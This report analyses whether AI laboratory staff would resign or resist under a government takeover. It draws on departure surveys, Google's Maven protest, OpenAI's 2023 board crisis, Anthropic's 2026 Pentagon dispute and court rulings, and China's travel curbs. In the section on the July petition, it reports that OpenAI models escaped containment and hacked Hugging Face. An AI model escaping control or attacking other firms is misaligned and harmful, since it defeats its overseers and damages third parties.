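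People often say they would leave a job or a country and then stay, as many Chinese-origin scientists in the United States seem to have done. Moving is expensive, families object, and someone who is angry now may be absorbed in a new project a few months later.

Surveys can also underestimate departures. Among the CSET respondents who gave their citizenship, 19% were not US citizens. In a laboratory of 1,000, that would be 190 people, and many of them might be unable to get a security clearance, whatever they thought of the government. Others might start out neutral about a takeover but leave after their closest colleagues resigned. The 240 would not include either group.

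Records of actual job moves avoid some of these problems. RAND's *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* found that more than 75% of the Defense Department's technical talent flows between 1998 and 2021 were outgoing, while arrivals and departures were about equal in most other sectors. Yet people in the defense community tended to stay in their jobs longer than people elsewhere. One possible explanation is that people who choose defense work are slow to leave it, but very few others move into it. If so, a nationalized laboratory would have more trouble replacing staff than keeping those who had chosen to stay. But these records, like the weapons laboratories' turnover rates, describe people who chose defense work.

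### A survey that would give a better estimate

A better survey would ask every employee of a frontier laboratory for a probability. Each person would estimate the chance of leaving within a year if nothing changed, and then the chance of leaving after a specified takeover. Adding up the differences gives the expected number of extra departures:

*extra departures = sum over all staff of (chance of leaving after a takeover − chance of leaving otherwise).*

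If 1,000 staff gave average chances of leaving of 30% with a takeover and 14% without one, the estimate would be 300 − 140 = 160 extra departures. If there was no takeover and only 10% left the next year, staff had overestimated their own departures by a factor of 1.4, and the survey team could divide 160 by 1.4 to get a corrected estimate of about 114. This correction assumes that people exaggerate equally in both cases, but they may well exaggerate more about a dramatic event that has never happened to them.

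A survey would have to describe the takeover specifically. It could give employees different versions at random, as CSET's experiment did. Some would read that everyone needed a security clearance, that the laboratory would work on weapons, or that company shares would be worth nothing. Others would read that rival laboratories were still hiring, or that the government had taken those over too. Comparing the answers would show which conditions drove people away, and a government could change some of them.

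The survey team could also ask employees what they would do if a quarter of their own team had already left, which would give some idea of whether a few resignations might lead to many more. The survey team should report the most essential researchers' answers separately, though it would be hard to keep anyone anonymous in a group of 20.

A high response rate seems achievable. When Sandia asked its staff of nearly 17,000 a single question about using AI at work, about half (8,573) answered, according to Sandia Lab News. But people are less likely to tell their employer that they plan to leave than that they find AI useful. An outside organization would have to run the survey, withhold respondents' names from both the company and the government, and check a year later who still worked there.

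Even then, some people would answer strategically. Staff who oppose a takeover have a reason to exaggerate their chance of leaving if they think officials will read the results, and those hoping for promotion under new management have a reason to understate it. Running the survey before anyone proposed taking over that laboratory would reduce both incentives but not remove them, because nationalization is already publicly debated.

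## Google's Project Maven protest and OpenAI's mass resignation threat

The surveys asked researchers what they would do individually, but staff who act together can sometimes change an employer's decision even if few of them leave. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In November 2023 OpenAI's board agreed to take back the chief executive it had just dismissed, after nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Neither revolt was about a government taking over a laboratory, so they are better evidence of how much power staff have than of how they feel about the state.

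### Google and Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video, in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company tried to conceal its role by working through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. Most employees outside the cloud division heard about the work only in February 2018, and the press revealed it in March.

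Early that year, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data on separate hardware. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), one person familiar with the dispute said a senior executive had postponed the feature, while another said the group had only reduced its scope. The feature was not very difficult to build, so Google could easily have given the job to someone else. The nine mattered mainly because other employees admired them and began protesting too.

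The protest letter asked Google to pull out of Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". It had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it and more than 4,000 by June, about 5% of Google's full-time staff.

Far fewer people resigned. Gizmodo (2018) reported in May that about a dozen employees were leaving in protest, and Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported a dozen or more. If 12 resigned, that was about one for every 330 who signed. Some of those leaving also had other complaints, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity. Tyler Breisacher, a developer who left in April, cited poor communication about the contract.

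On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Six days later the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons and technology that would "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as SecurityWeek's *Google Won’t Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons* reported. The protesters got neither the immediate cancellation nor the end to all military work that they had wanted. In a statement on the principles, Google said that it honored its contracts and would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, health care and other services.

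Google could afford this concession. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, though the company expected it to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was only about 0.2% of the $111 billion that its parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2017. The protest posed almost no threat to Google's staffing, but it was embarrassing, and the company had to consider its reputation and recruiting, since more than 700 academics had signed their own letter against the contract.

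### What happened after Google withdrew

The Pentagon found other suppliers. Maven already had several subcontractors in 2018, according to Firstpost. In early 2019 a Google executive told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company would take over Google's part and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service.

Palantir eventually built Maven into a system for finding targets and directing operations. The company won a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give the system stable long-term funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September. The protest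 changed what Google did for a few years, but it is hard to argue that it changed what the government did, except perhaps by causing a delay that the Pentagon could tolerate.

Google also became less willing to give in. In 2020 it rejected a staff letter against selling technology to the police (Fortune, 2020). In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins at its offices over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shared with Amazon to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google said the protesters had disrupted other people's work, and it fired more of them the following week. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its AI principles.

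In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) asked why staff had lost influence. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. Layoffs had also made people more worried about their jobs. By 2026 several of Google's competitors had accepted similar military terms, so employees who left over a Pentagon contract had fewer employers without one to choose from.

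### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and had no legal obligation to its investors. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, claiming he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his board seat and quit. Two senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, also resigned, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*.

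On Saturday night most of the staff publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman. Talks about Altman's return failed, and late on Sunday the board named Emmett Shear, former head of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. That night Microsoft said it would hire Altman to lead a new AI research group (The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023)).

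On Monday, OpenAI employees released a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. Otherwise, the signers said, they might leave for Microsoft, which had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", as quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. About 500 people had signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, or 97%.

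Two of the signers had helped bring about Altman's dismissal. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about his management, yet she signed first. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had told Altman he was fired. Both details come from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, as retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). After Sutskever changed sides, three directors held out. They still refused to resign on Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), but on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

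Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain had ended the crisis, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had forced the board to back down by offering everyone a job. Court testimony in May 2026 broadly supports this. Nadella said he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*). Sutskever testified that he had come to fear the dismissal could destroy the company (Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft*, 2026). But investors were also pressing the directors, and Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. The staff might not have won so quickly without such a rich ally.

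### Why people signed

Many employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was about to let staff sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and SemiAnalysis estimated that key employees' stakes were worth over $10 million each. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

Later accounts suggest that fewer people wanted to leave than signed the letter. Microsoft had promised to match everyone's pay, but Wccftech reported that the promise was only verbal, and that one employee doubted Microsoft would make up for the lost shares. Another said that nobody had wanted to work at Microsoft, and some felt pressure to sign. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* adds that many were relieved when they did not have to go.

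These accounts come from a few anonymous employees, so they cannot show how common such feelings were, but anyone who had not signed by Monday evening may well have felt conspicuous. The 97% is therefore a poor estimate of how many would have moved to Microsoft. Only a handful of people had resigned when SemiAnalysis wrote that a "mass exodus" to Microsoft was underway, and Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor all came back.

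### What makes a collective threat credible

An employer does not have to be certain that its staff will leave. Roughly speaking, it should give in when

*chance that staff carry out the threat × loss if they do > cost of giving in.*

An OpenAI investor who saw only a 20% chance that the staff would leave, but thought an exodus would wipe out the $80 billion company, would have faced an expected loss of $16 billion, which is a very good reason to settle. Google's expected loss from resignations was tiny, but dropping Maven also cost it very little.

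A threat to resign is more serious when many people make it at once, when each of them has somewhere to go, when the employer cannot replace them in time, and when they would lose little by leaving.

| Condition | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Many sign at once | Partly: about 5% of staff signed, over several months | Yes: 97% signed, nearly all within a day |
| Each has somewhere to go | Mostly: engineers were in demand, but nobody offered to hire them all | Yes, if Microsoft kept its verbal promise |
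| The employer cannot replace them in time | No: other engineers could do the work | Yes: almost nobody would have been left to train replacements |
| Leaving costs them little | No: they would have given up well-paid jobs for the sake of one contract | Only if nearly everyone left |

Employees who sign a protest are safer when many of their colleagues sign too. Google could fire 28 protesters in 2024 and carry on as before, but OpenAI's board could not have punished 747 people without losing nearly all of the company's staff.

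How much a researcher loses by resigning also depends on how many colleagues resign. Suppose that an OpenAI researcher held shares worth $10 million. Resigning alone would have meant giving up much of that money. If 700 others resigned too, the shares would have been worth very little whether the researcher stayed or left, so joining them would have cost almost nothing extra. But if most people expect their colleagues to stay, each of them has a good reason to stay too, and the threat of mass resignation fails.

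Microsoft's offer was unusually good because it would have kept most of the working group together. Staff would have had the same leader and colleagues, and Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that other companies, including Salesforce, were also trying to hire them, but a researcher who went to one of these alone would have lost most of these advantages. Employees disliked the idea of working at Microsoft, which weakened their threat to resign, but the directors could not know how many would refuse to go. They had only a few days to find out, and they would have lost the company if they guessed wrong.

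The Maven protest succeeded even though it failed most of these tests. It worked mainly through what Hirschman calls voice, and a few resignations showed that people were serious. That can be enough when staff ask for something their employer can easily give up, but staff who wanted to stop a takeover would be asking for something much harder to give up.

### If the employer were the state

OpenAI's directors gave in within five days, even though they had no share price to protect. They faced the prospect of controlling an empty company while its former staff did the same research at Microsoft, where the board had no say. A government has no share price to protect either, which seems to make it much harder to threaten than a company, but it could be in much the same position as the directors if it took over one laboratory and the staff moved to a rival.

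A government that took over an AI laboratory would be in a much stronger position if it also controlled the laboratory's rivals, because no rival could then offer to hire the whole staff, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's. Even private rivals might hesitate to make that offer. Microsoft was partly protecting its investment in OpenAI, while a company that sold to the government, or feared being taken over next, would have reason not to hire a state laboratory's whole staff at once. It might still hire them a few at a time, but an employer can absorb gradual losses more easily.

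Governments have sometimes accepted long delays to avoid giving in. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers, who were federal employees, went on strike illegally. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and fired the more than 11,000 who stayed out. Supervisors, military controllers and people who had not joined the strike kept a reduced flight schedule running, and the government took years to rebuild the workforce.

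South Korea's government also held out, with less success. In February 2024 most of the country's trainee doctors resigned over a plan to admit 2,000 more medical students a year. Many worked for private hospitals, but their dispute was with the state. Hospitals postponed operations, and after more than a year the government restored the old intake for 2026.

Researchers at a frontier AI laboratory would be harder to replace than the controllers, since the armed forces have no reserve of people who can train the most capable models. A government that controlled several laboratories could transfer staff between them, but only if they were willing. How long it would wait for replacements depends on why it took control. If it wanted to stay ahead of China, a year's delay might defeat the purpose. If it wanted to slow AI development, it might not much mind researchers leaving, provided they did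 not go abroad.

Staff would also find it harder to organize. OpenAI's employees could discuss the letter freely and give it to reporters, and senior executives signed it. In a state laboratory, the government would have appointed the executives. Closing mailing lists seems to have hurt organizers at Google, and secrecy rules would restrict communication much more.

A takeover could lower the cost of leaving. If the government made company shares worthless, staff would have much less to lose by resigning. Officials could prevent this by paying compensation in yearly installments to those who stayed, so that anyone who joined a mass resignation would lose the remaining payments.

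A government might still make concessions that leave it in control. General Groves lost little by letting Los Alamos stay civilian, since he kept control of the site and the purpose of the work. Researchers at an AI laboratory would probably have a better chance of winning such concessions than of stopping a takeover, especially if they negotiated before it happened, when rivals could still hire them and their own managers might take their side.

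## AI laboratory staff and the US government in 2026

In early 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI models without limits. In July more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The first group wanted to restrict the government's use of AI, while the second wanted the government to do more about AI companies. At least three employees left over one of these issues, far fewer than the number who signed.

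### The contract terms

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute. American intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense officials gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

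Anthropic's terms of use had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. But the company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used its models.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals would face the same demand.

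In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that the law had not caught up with AI. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them.

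The Pentagon held that the president and the military, rather than a supplier, should choose among lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. A commander would understandably refuse that. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that, as far as he knew, the two limits had never slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

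### The ultimatum and the designation

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He might instead make the company supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defense. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it. Amodei refused the terms on February 26.

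In jhallard's scenario, the first resignations come when the government forces a company to remove a model's refusals. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act came close to that point, but the Pentagon never carried it out, so Anthropic's staff never had to decide whether to work under such an order. An order might not have changed their work much, because the two limits were contract terms and nobody would have had to retrain a model unless the military also objected to how Claude behaved.

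On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that arrived on March 4 was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

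Anthropic and the government never reached a deal, and the government punished Anthropic by refusing to be its customer, which is almost the opposite of a takeover. Anthropic's staff kept their employer, their shares and most of their work, and did not have to apply for security clearances. The dispute is therefore evidence of how researchers react when the government pressures a private laboratory, which may differ from how they would react to working for the government.

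### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A procurement provision dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26, for Anthropic | April 8, refused to suspend the designation |
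| Main ruling | August 27, designation unlawful | September 25, designation lawful (2–1) |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None once the military has installed it | Enough, because Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates |
| Motives | The government was retaliating for criticism | Anthropic's good intentions made no difference |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which makes it hard to believe they considered the company a saboteur.

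The Washington judges gave more weight to the military's judgment from the start. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law concerned Anthropic's actions rather than its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a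 contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Katsas's reasoning could affect alignment researchers more than the designation itself did. Part of their job is to train models to refuse harmful requests. If that training can help make a company a supply chain risk, any laboratory that wants military contracts has a reason to limit it. jhallard also expects these researchers to resign first.

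The designation was still in force in late November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a forecast. In the meantime, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), contractors that rely on Claude for government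 work could be in breach of contract.

### The letters supporting Anthropic

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and staff at both companies organized before Anthropic's deadline passed. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees separately wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models.

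The joint letter gained signatures quickly at first. It had more than 200 on February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A day later, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, all confirmed as current employees, though some kept their names private. Fortune reported nearly 900 by March 10, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly 1,000.

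Google employees accounted for 86% of the signatures on February 28, but these 573 people were well under 1% of the company's workforce. About 5% had signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven. The comparison makes the 2026 protest look weaker than it was, because a few hundred people who build Gemini matter more in a dispute about Gemini than the same number in advertising sales. None of the published counts separates signers who build Gemini from those in other jobs.

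On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting it. They warned that punishing the company would have consequences for American "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). Dean, Google's chief scientist, was one of them. They signed in a personal capacity, but a junior engineer can criticize the Pentagon much more safely when the chief scientist has done so in court. Workers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies circulated similar letters (HRD, *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*).

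OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on February 27, within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The deal supposedly included a "safety layer", so OpenAI's staff may have got part of what they wanted. Amodei called the layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. He later apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. Fortune reported that "at least one staffer" had left, so there may have been others.

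### Google's classified work

That spring, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified projects, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers. The signers argued that classified networks are cut off from the internet, so the military could use Gemini for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without Google's employees knowing.

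The Anthropic case supports their argument. Anthropic's limits were in writing, but the company could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had to trust the Pentagon to follow those limits. Staff who cannot accept this would object for the same reason to classified work at a nationalized laboratory, even one that promised not to build weapons.

Google made its Pentagon deal despite an open letter against military use of its AI. One unnamed Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that a letter, probably the same one, had around 1,000 signatures by early May.

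### Pacing the Frontier

Staff at several AI companies signed the July petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Reported totals range from more than 1,000 to more than 1,200, probably because people kept signing.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Irish Times reported that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed companies were building AI too fast.

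Josh Engels left Google DeepMind in August. He objected to companies trying to build AI that improves itself, because nobody knew how to make that safe. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The hack had made him more afraid, but he described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until it "snapped". The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* covers both men but names no new employer for either.

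Coxon's views were common among people who stayed. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, said publicly that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was greater than 10%, and kept his job. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements that week. They evidently thought they could do more good inside the companies, or at least that leaving would not help.

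Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, gave staff a way to act on that belief. On September 10 she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, meant to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people considering leaving to ask how they could use their leverage by staying. A coalition like this makes protest from inside more effective, but it probably also reduces resignations.

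Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed. In November, Mint relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives were still divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted to pause training, and several doubted that management took safety seriously.

### Military use and state control

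The five main letters and briefs of 2026 made quite different requests.

| Action | Supporters | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Jeff Dean | More than 100 Google AI staff | Keep Gemini out of domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | Refuse the same two uses at both companies |
| Court brief | More than 30 at Google and OpenAI | Rule for Anthropic |
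| Letter to Sundar Pichai | More than 560 at Google, later perhaps 1,000 | Refuse all classified work |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | More than 1,100 at several companies | Government support for an international effort to pace AI |

A researcher could consistently sign both the first letter and the last, since someone may want the government to restrain AI companies but not to use their models to watch its own citizens. Opposition to military use therefore differs from opposition to state control, and a forecast of resignations after a takeover based on signatures on the military letters would include some people who might welcome the takeover.

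But signing "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't imply support for nationalization either. The signers wanted the government to help slow a race, which a treaty or a regulator might do while their employers stayed private. Of the five requests, only the refusal of classified work would directly conflict with most forms of state control.

These researchers would probably care more about the government's purpose than its legal powers. Someone who signed in July might stay at a nationalized laboratory meant to develop AI slowly and carefully, but resign from one meant to beat China. In September Trump rejected calls to slow down and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Many of the July signers would therefore probably see a takeover by his administration as an attempt to beat China, though a later government might have different aims.

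### Signatures and departures

The joint letter, the Google letter and "Pacing the Frontier" drew about 3,100 signatures in total. Many people must have signed more than one, and some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. The number of different people who signed was between about 1,100, if the overlap was as large as possible, and about 3,100, if there was none.

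Kalinowski, Engels and Coxon are the three named departures, which is between one for every 370 signers and one for every 1,000. The ratio at Google in 2018 was about one for every 330. These ratios compare only scale, because it is not clear that any of the three had signed a letter. They suggest that signing was common and resigning was rare, as with Maven.

Named resignations are a poor measure of how many people left for reasons of conscience. If the 1,100 signers of "Pacing the Frontier" leave their jobs at an ordinary rate of 10% a year, 110 will be gone by the following July. Some will leave partly over safety concerns but not say so publicly, since a public accusation can annoy a future employer. Others will leave for better pay, and reporters may still count them as protesters. The Straits Times called Coxon's departure part of a "growing exodus" of safety-focused scientists, but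 it named only one other person. Showing an exodus would require comparing how many safety researchers left in 2026 with how many left in earlier years.

The low number of resignations is also weak evidence of how staff would respond to a takeover. The people who signed in February worked for companies that the government had not punished, and those who signed in July were asking for government action that had not happened. The signers' employers, pay and access to information had not changed. They could make their point by signing, without giving up their jobs.

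### What the staff changed

The researchers' influence was clearest at OpenAI. Curi reports that Greg Brockman scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent auditing.

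OpenAI says its policies follow from how quickly its technology is advancing. Executives were also responding to a political backlash and had come to expect some regulation, so they may have changed course for several reasons. The canceled donation is the best evidence for staff influence because the researchers had specifically criticized its intended recipient. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers, which suggests that at least one investor took the risk of departures seriously.

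Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, but does not explain how. The researchers' influence is hard to separate from Amodei's own views, because he wanted the same two limits and said that giving them up would betray the company's purpose. Staff pressure would have mattered most if he had been tempted to compromise, perhaps in early March, when Michael thought an agreement was close.

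The staff had much less effect on the government. Judges and the wording of the law limited the supply chain designation, but it stood. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who did not raise such concerns. "We Will Not Be Divided" was meant to deprive the Pentagon of those alternatives, but it failed when OpenAI made its deal.

If every leading laboratory had refused the Pentagon, the result might have been more state control, because the Pentagon would have had no comparable supplier and much more reason to use the Defense Production Act. The Cairo Review expects that if employees revolt against defense work, officials will turn to legal powers, security classifications and contract pressure instead of waiting for the market to solve the problem. Some officials may already see researchers as an obstacle. One person close to the administration told Axios that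 researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

OpenAI also fired three employees on October 1 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Axios presented the firings as a limit on dissent, though it is not clear that the three were dissenters. OpenAI also had a good reason to enforce its security rules, because its models had just attacked another firm. Even so, staff who had been organizing in office channels and group chats would probably become more careful about what they shared there.

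Researchers would have less freedom to criticize a state laboratory on some subjects and more protection on others. Private laboratories have let their best-known researchers criticize company strategy on social media. In a classified project, sharing secret information can be a crime as well as grounds for dismissal. But the First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers. When a public employee speaks as a citizen about a matter of public concern, courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's need to run its operations. A researcher at a nationalized laboratory might therefore be safer from dismissal for calling AI development reckless than one at OpenAI, if the criticism revealed nothing secret.

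## Legal powers to stop researchers or companies from leaving

China already restricts foreign travel by some of its leading AI researchers. The US government could probably stop an AI company from moving its chips and money abroad, but it has much less power to stop staff from resigning or emigrating. A takeover would strengthen that power, mainly by turning what researchers know into government secrets.

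### China's travel limits

China has for years controlled foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In May 2026, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, said officials had begun applying similar controls to top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the controls had been extended to their families.

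| Reported | Restriction | People covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Employer keeps passports | Key research staff at DeepSeek | News reports |
| May 2026 | Official approval before foreign trips | Some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies | Unnamed sources |
| September 2026 | Official approval, even for short trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources |
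| July 2026, in force from September 15 | Exit bans | Citizens who break technology-export and similar rules | Published regulation |

Only the regulation is public. The other reports are consistent with one another, but none gives the number of people affected. That number is hard to estimate because officials reportedly choose individuals by how important their work is to the country, not just by rank or employer.

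Enforcement seems to depend heavily on employers. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff, according to a report relayed by NDTV. The Decoder cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was responsible. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes similar confusion elsewhere, with employers collecting passports sometimes as company policy and sometimes on government guidance. Unlike residents of the Soviet closed cities, these engineers don't live behind a fence. The limits on families probably make defection during an approved trip less likely, since a researcher would have to leave a spouse or child behind.

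China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), as translated by Sinocism, lets the commerce ministry and other national departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for the ban, and officials may withhold the reasons if national security is at stake.

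Specialists disagree about how far this power extends. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that a ban requires a violation and that nobody can lose the right to leave solely because of their job or employer. The Japanese export-control body CISTEC reads the power more broadly in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), saying that the regulation gives a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if the person has not broken a specific law such as the export-control rules. The wording favors Song and Guan, but officials decide what "may endanger" security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn how China uses the power only from actual cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). If Song and Guan are right, the approval system that Bloomberg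 described must have some other basis, such as secrecy rules or informal pressure.

### The Manus founders

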